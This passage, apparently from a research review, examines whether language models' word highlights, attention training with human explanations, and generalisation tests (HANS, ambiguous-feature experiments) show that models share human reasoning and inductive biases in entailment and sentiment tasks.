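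Masking the highlighted words began to affect Mistral's and Llama-2's answers on e-SNLI only after fine-tuning, when the models could do the task. This may reflect shared reasoning, but once a model starts using its input, masking any content words may change its answers.

The early overlap could also reflect a shared inductive bias. A learner has such a bias before it sees the training data, and these models apparently favoured words such as "five" and "ten" before they were trained on entailment. But a preference for content words is too weak a bias to decide between competing rules. A learner with this preference could learn to compare "five children" with "ten children", or it could equally learn that a number in the hypothesis usually means contradiction.

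### The same words for different reasons

A model can choose the right words without relating them correctly. Sun and colleagues see a sign of this on SNLI, where BERT agreed with people less on pairs of phrases than on words, although agreement on pairs was higher relative to chance. The distinction itself is sound, but two sentences from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) show why even correct pairs don't remove the problem.

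The premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". A person sees that the actor pays in both sentences and answers that the premise entails the hypothesis. If asked for evidence, they might mark "judge", "paid" and "actor".

Another model might use a much simpler rule, giving entailment a probability of 0.95 if the premise contains every content word of the hypothesis, and 0.10 otherwise. We can calculate Shapley values for the words in the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed. The probability rises only when "judge", "paid" and "actor" are all present, so each scores a third of the 0.85 rise, or about 0.28. "The", "was" and "by" score zero. The top three words are the ones the person marked, so the overlap is perfect. Masking any of them in the premise lowers the probability to 0.10, so the removal test also gives an excellent result.

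Pairing the words doesn't help either. The rule matches "judge", "paid" and "actor" in one text with the same words in the other. SpanEx would contain the same three low-level pairs, because its software automatically links words that appear in both texts.

If the judge and the actor change places in the premise, it becomes "The actor was paid by the judge", and the two readers part ways:

| Premise | Person's answer to "The actor paid the judge" | Answer from the word-overlap rule |
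|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | Entailed, because the actor pays in both | Entailed, because all the words match |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | Not entailed, because the judge pays | Entailed, because all the words match |

The attribution scores and the pairs of matching words are all the same as before. A person who also marked "was" and "by" would reveal a difference, since those words show who is paying. But people mostly highlight content words, and the SpanEx software discards matches between function words. So even with a flawless attribution method and unanimous annotators, comparing highlights would miss the difference between the person and the rule.

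### Word overlap and the HANS test

Real models behaved much like the imaginary one. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, but entails it in only half the pairs. A third of the pairs only reuse the words, as in the example of the judge and the actor. In another third, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced". In the rest, it is a complete clause of the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that the hypothesis alone wouldn't reveal the label.

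BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI with more varied texts, was about 84 percent accurate on the ordinary test. On HANS it nearly always answered "entailment", so it was almost perfect on the half of the pairs where that was correct and far below chance on the other half. It got every pair wrong when the two sentences differed only in having the subject and object swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

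People found HANS difficult too, but in a different way. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent, and three linguists averaged 97 percent. The crowd workers were about as accurate on the entailed pairs (75 percent) as on the others (77 percent), so they weren't simply following word overlap.

The training data explain much of BERT's failure. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 pairs in which the word-overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it fails. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the rule and learn an exception for negation. The data therefore give a model very little incentive to work out who did what to whom.

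When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on the test without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. So it was able to use word order. But what it learned could still be shallow. In another run, the researchers left out passive premises that entail the hypothesis but kept those that don't. BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, including pairs like the first one about the judge and the actor. It had apparently replaced "matching words mean entailment" with something like "a passive premise means no entailment".

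Models of the kind used in most highlight studies still have this problem seven years after HANS was released. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning is 84.6 percent accurate on MultiNLI but only 9.5 percent accurate on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. Accuracy on these pairs varies considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The paper's method, which finds shortcuts in the data and reduces their influence on training, raises accuracy on these pairs to 54.3 percent, with an even larger spread. The BERT that Zang and Liu fine-tuned on e-SNLI's version of SNLI scored 56.8 percent on the whole of HANS, where a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50.

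A larger model does better but still leans toward predicting entailment. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.9 percent on the entailed half of HANS and 42.3 percent on the non-entailed half in the "Prompt" condition. That model dates from 2024, and the result can't be extended to today's much stronger models.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In drawing inferences from metaphors, the model scored highest on the datasets whose premises and hypotheses shared the most text. This is weaker evidence than HANS because the datasets also differ in other ways, and nobody varied the overlap while keeping the meaning constant.

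HANS is limited evidence against shared reasoning, because few SNLI hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise. The rule that BERT follows on HANS therefore can't explain its success with violins and laundry. Most items require the model to distinguish compatible words from conflicting ones, and it seems to do this fairly well. RoBERTa was also doing more than counting matching words when the girl was moved from a green field to the Sahara. Models like these appear to share much of people's knowledge of word meanings, but they are much less reliable about how grammar assigns roles to the words. Highlights mainly capture knowledge of word meanings.

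### One answer from different mechanisms

Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that people and models can reach the same prediction through "distinct reasoning mechanisms". In their example, a network learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre has more patients with cancer and stamps the time in a corner of its images. A doctor and the network might both diagnose cancer, the doctor from the tissue and the network from the timestamp. They conclude that a match with human judgment supports an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness.

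The conclusion is right, but the example makes the problem look easier than it is. The doctor and the network use different parts of the image, so an accurate attribution method would reveal the difference, and close agreement would be evidence against the network's use of the timestamp. With the judge and the actor, the person and the rule use exactly the same words, so a better attribution method would not reveal a difference.

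A transformer and a brain differ physically in many ways, and if any such difference ruled out shared reasoning, no experiment would be needed. It is more useful to ask whether they follow the same rule, meaning that their answers still match when the input changes in relevant ways.

People don't always follow the careful rule either. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment with confusing sentences such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some people said that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence means only that he played while the violin gathered dust. If a model made the same mistake, its agreement with people would reflect a similarity in how they process language, even though both had used a shortcut and neither had reasoned well. The crowd workers' errors on HANS were balanced, which suggests that BERT's preference for entailment is a different kind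 of mistake.

### Does the cause matter to users?

Agreement may still be useful even if it comes from a surface correlation. A fact-checker who sees "1979" and "1995" marked in the Lyonne item can confirm the verdict in seconds, whether the model compared the two dates or only detected a missing number. The marks help because they point to good evidence that the user can then reason from.

This works only while the user checks. In the second pair about the judge and the actor, the model could mark "judge", "paid" and "actor" and give the wrong answer. A hurried reader might accept it because the three words look sensible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal such as a better decision, and warns that unfaithful explanations can create unjustified confidence.

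Sun and colleagues estimated, without human participants, how useful a network's most important words are for predicting its answers. They trained a second network to predict the first network's answers, either from the plain text or from text in which symbols marked those words, and measured how much the marks improved F1. Phrase pairs, the form that agreed best with people, usually helped most, by up to 7.9 points.

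Within that experiment, however, closer agreement with people didn't reliably bring a larger improvement. For BERT on SNLI, phrase pairs from attention weights matched human pairs far better than those from Shapley values or integrated gradients, but gave the smallest improvement, at 2.0 points. The largest improvement in the main set-up, 8.3 points, came from single words that Shapley values picked for BART on SNLI, although those words matched the human annotations less well than random words did. On FEVER, the phrase pairs that matched people better helped more, for both models. These results are too mixed to treat agreement as a substitute for measuring usefulness, and a neural network stood in for the user in every case.

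The benefit may also depend on the user. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues collected highlights for sentiment and common-sense questions from six groups of people, and the groups differed systematically in what they marked. The models' evidence generally matched the highlights of older or white annotators best. Some of the study's agreement scores were no better than chance, so these differences need confirming, and the study didn't cover entailment or fact verification. But if people trust a model because it marks the words they would have marked, an average agreement score can hide differences in trust between groups.

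## What happens when models are trained to attend to highlighted words?

The models compared with people so far learned only from labels. Researchers can also train a model on people's highlights and check whether it improves. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) describes a growing interest in using human explanations to "inject useful inductive biases into models". Highlights should hardly help if fine-tuned models already share the human bias, but they should help more than random words do if people's choices contain useful information that the models lack.

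A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) point out that the highlights may be redundant because the model already relies on similar cues, or harmful because they steer it away from shortcuts that had raised its score.

### How the highlights enter the training

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces only the error on the labels, called the label loss. The usual way to train on highlights is to add a second term:

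total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss measures the gap between the model's attribution scores and the highlights, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, note that the attribution method must be fast enough to run during training. Many studies, including *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) on hate speech, therefore use attention weights. At test time the model receives only the text.

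For entailment, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used this version:

total loss = label loss + (λ / H) × Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

Here a_hi is the attention that head h gives to token i from the first position in the sequence, and H is the number of heads trained this way. The target d_i is 0 for each unmarked token and 1 divided by the number of marked tokens for each marked token.

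In the pair "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the marked words are "women", "men", "running" and "walking", and each has an attention target of 0.25. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each of the eight words 0.125, so its penalty is 8 × 0.125², or 0.125. The penalty is zero when the head divides all its attention equally among the four marked words. The target doesn't indicate that "women" clashes with "men" rather than with "walking", so this training can teach a model which words matter but not how they relate.

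### Small gains on entailment

Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all 550,152 training pairs in e-SNLI. They built the attention targets from the highlights and the content words of the written explanations. For neutral pairs, they used the explanations alone so that the targets could cover both sentences, since workers could highlight only the hypothesis. They tried each of the 12 attention heads in the last layer separately and then trained the best three together.

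They also ran a control in which they shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence. These are the accuracies in percent, with the human-target and ordinary models averaged over 25 random seeds:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MultiNLI (average of two sets) | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
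| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | – |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | – |

The gain on SNLI is about 39 more correct answers out of 9,824. The gains on SNLI-hard and MultiNLI are about twice as large, which suggests that the highlights helped BERT rely less on quirks of its training data. The gain on HANS is not significant after correction for the number of test sets, and even with it BERT scores not far above chance.

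Attention changed much more than accuracy. In the ordinary model, 23 percent of the last layer's attention from the first position went to the premise and the separator after it. Training all 12 heads to match human highlights raised that share to 51 percent. The share going to punctuation fell from 14.2 to 0.9 percent, and the share going to nouns rose from 28.1 to 54.3 percent.

Stacey and colleagues suggest that the shift of attention to the premise may explain the gain on SNLI-hard, which consists of items that a hypothesis-only model got wrong. Their control makes it doubtful that this is the full explanation. When they shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, accuracy on SNLI-hard fell below that of the ordinary model, even though the premise's share of the target stayed the same. So it must also matter which premise words receive the attention.

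It is less clear that people's specific choices matter. Shuffling moves much of the target attention onto full stops and words such as "the", so the control may have failed only because it directed attention to useless tokens. Shuffling the targets only among nouns, verbs and adjectives could have separated the effect of human choices from that of a general preference for content words. The researchers also describe no separate tuning for the shuffled targets, and attention heads that suit human targets may not suit random ones.

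### Other attempts on e-SNLI and FEVER

Carton and colleagues trained one BERT to select words and another to predict the label from the selected words. When they used the highlights as a simple training target for the first model, accuracy on e-SNLI was 87.8 percent, compared with 89.7 percent for an ordinary BERT. They then tried 36 variants, including some that penalised missing a highlighted word more heavily than selecting an extra one. The best reached 90.1 percent, which was not significantly better than the ordinary BERT.

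On FEVER, the best of 72 variants raised accuracy from 90.2 to 91.5 percent, a significant gain. That variant selected whole sentences and marked them for the second network without hiding the rest. An ordinary BERT was 89.4 percent accurate when given only the evidence people had marked, slightly below its score on the full text. The unmarked sentences were therefore not misleading it much, and better selection could add little. Carton and colleagues did not train on random sentences for comparison, so the gain may not depend on which sentences people chose.

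Kamp and colleagues compared BERT, ModernBERT, and two models that process text only from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo, on six datasets. They divided each model's F1 score after attention training by its score after ordinary training, so a ratio above 1 is a gain. On e-SNLI the ratios were 1.00 for BERT and Pythia, 0.98 for ModernBERT and 0.99 for GPT-Neo.

This is consistent with the earlier gain. An increase from 89.77 to 90.17 is a ratio of 1.004, which falls within Kamp and colleagues' confidence interval for BERT of 0.995 to 1.012. With three runs per model, they could not have detected such a small effect. The slight losses for ModernBERT and GPT-Neo at least show that training on e-SNLI highlights doesn't reliably help.

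The results on other tasks were mixed. The ratio was 1.14 for BERT and 0.93 for Pythia when they recognised arguments on topics absent from their training data. ModernBERT reached 1.22 on one version of a hate speech dataset, where its ordinary F1 was only 0.50. The study has no control with randomly highlighted words, so even the large gains may not come from the human choice of words.

Kamp and colleagues also asked whether training on highlights helps a model more when the highlights are sufficient by themselves. For BERT, the gain from training had a correlation of −0.49 with the sufficiency difference for the correct label, where a smaller difference means more sufficient highlights. They expected a negative correlation, but with only six datasets the result is far from significant (p = 0.33).

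Across individual items, the models tended to do better when the difference was large, which the researchers attribute to the influence of the surrounding text. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A difference above 0.5 requires the correct label to have a probability above 0.5 on the full text, so the ordinary model's prediction is right. A difference below −0.5 requires that probability to be below 0.5, which makes the prediction wrong when there are only two labels. The researchers found exactly these thresholds for BERT on the two-label argument task. Sufficiency therefore remains a poor guide to which highlights are worth training on.

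### Random words work almost as well on small datasets

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, compared highlights with random words more thoroughly, though not on entailment or fact verification. They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on four datasets: long film reviews (IMDb), short review snippets (SST), hate speech (HateXplain) and comments for or against a topic (VAST). They used five versions of the explanation loss and trained on 100, 200 or 500 examples and on the full training sets.

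For the control, they randomly chose as many target words in each text as people had highlighted, using only unhighlighted words where possible. The control therefore often trained the model to attend to words that people had passed over, so the control should be easy to beat.

These are the F1 scores for BERT on IMDb, multiplied by 100. The last two columns are averages over the five versions of the loss:

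| Training reviews | No attention target | Highlighted words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 62 | 55 |
| 200 | 48 | 66 | 64 |
| 500 | 74 | 89 | 87 |
| 1,472 (all) | 92 | 93 | 91 |

Training on highlights helped most with 200 and 500 reviews, but training on random words produced nearly 90 percent of that gain. With 100 reviews, random words produced none of the gain from highlights, and with the full set neither kind of target made much difference. The scores are noisy because each comes from only three seeds. The ordinary model also did worse with 200 reviews than with 100, which suggests that some of its training runs failed and that the extra loss term helped mainly by preventing such failures.

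Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that the extra term acts as noise that keeps a model from memorising its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Models trained without attention targets began to memorise after roughly 70 to 100 steps, while those trained with targets did not. The loss curves for highlighted and random words looked much alike.

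*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) describes a similar result for models that answer questions about images. Training them to rely on random image regions worked about as well as using regions based on human judgments. This held even when the researchers picked new random regions every epoch, which could not have taught the models where the evidence was.

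Herrewijnen and colleagues call their random-word baseline unexplored, but Stacey and colleagues had already run a close equivalent and got the opposite result. The amount of data may explain the difference. Memorisation is a much more serious problem with 500 reviews than with 550,152 sentence pairs, so noise could help in the small setting and hurt in the large one. The tasks also differ, so the IMDb result doesn't show that random words would match highlights on e-SNLI.

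The other datasets in the 2026 paper provide less evidence than they seem to. The VAST test set has only 21 texts, so one answer changes accuracy by almost five points. The appendix also lists identical BERT results for SST and HateXplain, so at least one set of results must be wrong.

### When the training data contain a shortcut

Human highlights did better than random words in an experiment with a planted shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 IMDb reviews and altered the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of them. They replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks with question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the marks reversed.

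These are BERT's F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and again averaged over the five losses:

| Altered training reviews | Test reviews | No attention target | Highlighted words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unaltered | 89 | 89 | 88 |
| 50% | Unaltered | 83 | 83 | 79 |
| 75% | Unaltered | 55 | 77 | 60 |
| 25% | Reversed marks | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| 50% | Reversed marks | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 75% | Reversed marks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

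When three quarters of the reviews were altered, training BERT to attend to the highlighted words preserved much of its ability to classify ordinary reviews, while training it to attend to random words mostly did not. The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so the advantage of the highlights can't come only from drawing attention away from those marks. The words people chose also contained useful information about sentiment.

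But training on the highlights did not remove the shortcut. When the punctuation pointed to the wrong label, BERT still followed it almost every time, even though it had learned more about the words in the reviews. A person who judged reviews by their content would not make these errors, so training on human highlights did not give BERT the human preference for content over punctuation.

DeBERTa relied less on the shortcut than BERT did, so reliance on it depends partly on the model. After training without any attention target on the set with three quarters of the reviews altered, DeBERTa scored 88 on unaltered reviews, compared with BERT's 55.

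### Does the training change what a model relies on?

All these experiments assume that a model trained to attend to highlighted words comes to rely on them. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by training with one attribution method and measuring the result with other methods. They fine-tuned a long-text version of RoBERTa on SST, with 15 seeds per setting.

In the usual set-up, they added the two losses together and used the last layer's attention for the explanation loss. They also tried a stricter one:

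minimise the label loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest explanation loss the model could reach if it ignored the labels. In the strict training shown below, they used attention rollout, which covers all layers. ALTI and DecompX, which they used only for measurement, trace each token's contribution through the network.

The scores show how often a highlighted token ranks above an unhighlighted one, in percent, so 50 is chance:

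| Method used for measuring | Ordinary training | Usual training, last-layer attention | Strict training, attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The usual training more than doubled the agreement between the targeted attention weights and the highlighted words. Among the other measures, ALTI rose modestly and the rest barely changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model can satisfy the explanation loss in its last layer while lower layers continue to use other words. This is possible because the vectors that reach the last layer already mix information from different words.

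Yet this training did improve results on new kinds of text. On longer film reviews, average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer seeds produced a poor model. The improvement is therefore little evidence that the model relied more on the highlighted words, which fits the results from random targets.

Herrewijnen and colleagues found the same split with Shapley values. For DeBERTa on the full SST data, one version of the loss raised agreement between attention and highlights from 0.53 to 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but agreement between Shapley values and highlights went from 0.57 to 0.56.

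By every measure, the strict training changed what the model relied on, but it also made the model less accurate. F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the SST test set and from 91.0 to 89.6 on the longer reviews. If the ordinary model had already relied almost entirely on highlighted words, the constraint should have lowered F1 very little.

That is some evidence against a close match, at least for sentiment. But the constraint is extreme, because its target gives every highlighted word the same weight and every other word none, and people don't weigh words that way either. An algorithm derives the SST highlights from sentiment ratings that people gave to individual phrases, so the highlights aren't direct reports of people's reasons. The model and people could still match more loosely.

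### What a small gain implies about a prior match

Highlights may have only a tiny effect on e-SNLI because BERT already relied on the words people mark. But the effect would also be tiny, whatever words BERT relied on before, if attention training mostly changes the last layer's attention weights. Before treating the small gain as evidence that BERT already relied on those words, researchers would have to show that the training changed which words the model used, for example with a second attribution method.

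When Stacey and colleagues trained the last layer's attention heads on e-SNLI, the effect spread to the layer below, where the premise's share of attention rose from 31 to 54 percent. However, they measured only attention, and a larger share for the premise doesn't show that the model relied more on the particular words people had marked.

To the extent that human targets helped on e-SNLI, BERT's prior did not fully match the human one. Training on human targets beat training on shuffled targets by 0.67 points on SNLI and 1.31 on SNLI-hard, so the human targets contained something useful that BERT had not fully learned from half a million labels. BERT may have learned from them which words decide a particular pair, or only that nouns and verbs generally matter more than full stops.

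DeBERTa gained less from human targets than BERT did. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.59 to 92.69 percent, which removed about 1.3 percent of its errors, compared with 3.9 percent of BERT's. A stronger model may already use more of the words people consider important, or its remaining errors may be on pairs with doubtful labels, where no highlight would help.

Even complete redundancy would not show that models share human inductive biases, because half a million labels could lead learners with different biases to the same words. A bias has more influence when examples are scarce or when several rules fit them. Herrewijnen and colleagues created both conditions, but only with single texts, which don't require a model to compare a premise with a hypothesis or a claim with its evidence.

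## How could a shared inductive bias be tested directly?

Highlight comparisons examine models that have already learned from thousands of labels, so they can't separate a model's own preferences from the effect of its training data. To isolate those preferences, researchers train a learner on examples that two rules fit equally well, then test it on examples where the rules give different answers. Linguists first used this design on people. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) describes a 2014 experiment in which participants learned phrases in a made-up language with one modifier per noun. When they later had to combine two modifiers, they preferred orders that kept the adjective nearer the noun, as in "two fluffy dogs", although the training hadn't favoured those orders.

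### Two rules for the same entailment data

Suppose a learner sees pairs of sentences labelled X or Y, with no description of the task. The word-overlap rule labels a pair X if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the meaning rule labels it X if the premise entails the hypothesis.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap rule | Meaning rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The judge paid the actor. | X | X | Training |
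| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The doctor visited the banker. | Y | Y | Training |
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | X | Y | Testing |
| The dog slept. | The animal slept. | Y | X | Testing |

A rule's score is the share of test pairs on which the learner gives that rule's answer. If a learner answers X on 45 of 50 pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, and Y on 40 of 50 pairs like the one about the dog, the overlap rule scores 0.85 and the meaning rule scores 0.15.

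The test needs both kinds of pair because a learner that always answered X would appear to follow the overlap rule perfectly on the doctor and lawyer example, but would score 0.5 on the balanced set. HANS has only the first kind of pair, so it can't by itself distinguish a preference for overlap from a tendency to answer "entailment".

The rule "answer X if the premise is passive" fits the two training rows above as well as either intended rule does, so a real training set has to vary every feature that the intended rules don't use. The learner must also be able to learn both intended rules, because otherwise its choice between them doesn't show a preference.

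### Pretraining and the preference for linguistic rules

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on RoBERTa with single sentences. They crossed four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained "the", and every sentence labelled 0 had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other. The score runs from 1, if the model always follows the linguistic feature, to −1, if it always follows the surface one.

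The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and added the public RoBERTa base, which had seen about 30 billion. They ran 3,471 fine-tunings, including control runs with unambiguous labels. Most models passed the controls, which showed that they could detect the linguistic features. But when the training data fit both a linguistic feature and a surface feature, the 12 models pretrained on less data mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public model regularly preferred the linguistic feature, though it often did not.

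The preference also varied with the surface feature, as the models rarely chose sentence length over a linguistic feature but often chose capitalisation. A model can therefore have a bias that looks human on one pair of rules but not on another.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training data with counterexamples to the surface rule. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule when counterexamples made up between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the data, while those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 percent. In SNLI, 0.1 percent of the training set would be about 550 pairs. If entailment resembles these tasks, ordinary training data could easily override a model's initial preference.

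A footnote in the study is relevant to SpanEx, where antonyms gave the clearest results. The researchers had planned a task about whether a sentence contains antonyms, such as "little" and "big", but dropped it because, even with unambiguous labels, only the public RoBERTa could learn it. Models seem to need a great deal of text to become sensitive to antonyms. The researchers expect entailment to need even more, since it draws on grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world.

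These results treat pretraining as part of the learner. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) does so explicitly, counting anything that leads a model to generalise one way rather than another as an inductive bias. That is reasonable for a comparison with adults, who also have years of language experience before they start a task. But the public RoBERTa was trained on far more text than a person reads. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) covers models trained on more human-like amounts of text. Their scores on the tasks from Warstadt's group were mostly negative, though a few designs such as ELC-BERT did well.

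### Predicting which rule a model adopts

A model that can detect a linguistic feature may still use a surface feature because it is easier to find. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measured this ease by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's values to someone who already has the model's representations. If a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately, the MDL is low.

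The first experiment used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the misleading cue. When the correct rule was the presence of a 1, the network dropped the cue even if counterexamples made up only 0.1 percent of the training data. It kept using the cue, even when counterexamples were common, if the correct rule was that the first and last numbers matched. That rule had a minimum description length (MDL) of about 398 kilobits, compared with 0.4 kilobits for the cue.

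The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences in 20 artificial datasets, each with a grammatical rule and a misleading cue. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model performed almost perfectly. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, and for the easiest rules it needed none. The rank correlations were −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

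Part of that correlation may come from how MDL was estimated. To estimate it for a grammatical rule, Lovering and colleagues trained the model to distinguish sentences with only the cue from sentences with both features, which is the same distinction it must learn to stop relying on the cue. They also say they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes the choice.

Still, the idea explains BERT's behaviour on HANS well. They point out that a classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90 percent accuracy, so BERT isn't missing the information. Word overlap is probably easier to use. If clashing nouns are also easy to extract, the same account would explain why models rely on them, and the explanation wouldn't require human-like reasoning.

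### One architecture, many rules

Which rule a model learns can also depend on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test items, every copy was between 83.6 and 84.8 percent accurate, and two copies gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. On HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, with a mean of 19 percent.

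MultiNLI contains some counterexamples, but evidently too few to determine which rule a model learns. The SpanEx study kept the best of three copies of each model, but on this evidence, a copy's ordinary accuracy is a very weak indicator of which rule it follows when the usual cues conflict.

Averages can mislead here too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on 80 copies of a small language model trained on data that fit both a grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. With some mixtures of data, the copies' scores on the test sentences clustered near 0 and 100 percent, so a mean of 50 percent could describe none of the copies. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that models with similar training data became stable only once they consistently followed one of the two rules.

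McCoy and colleagues contrast this variation with people, who converge on similar grammars despite hearing different sentences as children. They suggest that BERT's biases are too weak to determine which of several equally well-fitting rules it learns. If so, comparing the spread of rules across copies of the model with the spread across people would be better than asking whether "the model" shares a human bias.

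### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave prompts to two versions of GPT-3, each with 16 labelled examples in which two features explained the labels equally well. They then tested each version on 1,200 items where the two features predicted different labels, and repeated this with three sets of examples.

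For sentiment, both versions strongly preferred the meaning of a review to cues such as its length or final punctuation. On MultiNLI, the original model, davinci, tended to follow cues such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, preferred entailment every time.

That looks like a more human bias, but the researchers suggest instruction training may have exposed the model to similar tasks. A model already trained on entailment labels may recognise the task and not need to choose between rules. The problem is worse for current models, which have had much more instruction training.

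When each example came with an explanation based on the alternative feature, text-davinci-002's average use of that feature across tasks rose from 30.5 to 64.3 percent. Telling people to "decide whether the second sentence follows" would presumably have an even larger effect, so a fair comparison has to give people and models the same instructions.

Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared data containing a misleading feature at rates of 10 and 90 percent, on tasks including mathematics and questions about documents. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher rate.

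### People and models with the same examples

None of these model experiments included people. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on identical prompts. Each prompt had two labelled sentences that differed in two features, such as whether the sentence contained a proper noun and whether it contained a negation. The instructions did not name the feature that determined the label.

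When negation was the intended feature, people were right every time, so they must have been choosing it over proper nouns. The models did no better than guessing. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people may have a bias towards negation that the models lack. This is a small result from one pair of features, but it directly compares the preferences of people and models.

More recent models also differ from people in a number game, where the player sees a few outputs of an unknown program and judges which other numbers it might produce. One item in *CogGym* (2026) gives 15, 39 and 35. Only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. The item comes from a selection of extreme disagreements, so it isn't typical. But Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and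 Large Language Models*, report more generally that people switch between rules and similarity, while the models rely more on mathematical rules.

The closest precedent for a test on entailment is a study of grammar. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences. Its subjects were always white and its objects always red, a pattern that fits no known English verb. Some training sentences put the object first, as in "It is the … that the … has always blorked", so noun order alone didn't show which noun was the subject. Participants then had to place the nouns in passive sentences.

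People did about as well on passives as on actives. All the models, which included BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama, did worse on passives. In another version, the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, as with "sip". In that version, BERT did equally well on both and Llama did better on passives, but GPT-2 and some others still did worse on passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that people can rely on grammatical form alone, while the models need a similar verb that they have already learned.

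The human result comes from people who had learned the verb. The researchers excluded 38 of 118 participants, mostly because they hadn't mastered the active sentences in training. But the exclusions didn't depend on how participants did on the passive sentences, so they don't explain why the remaining participants handled the passives so well.

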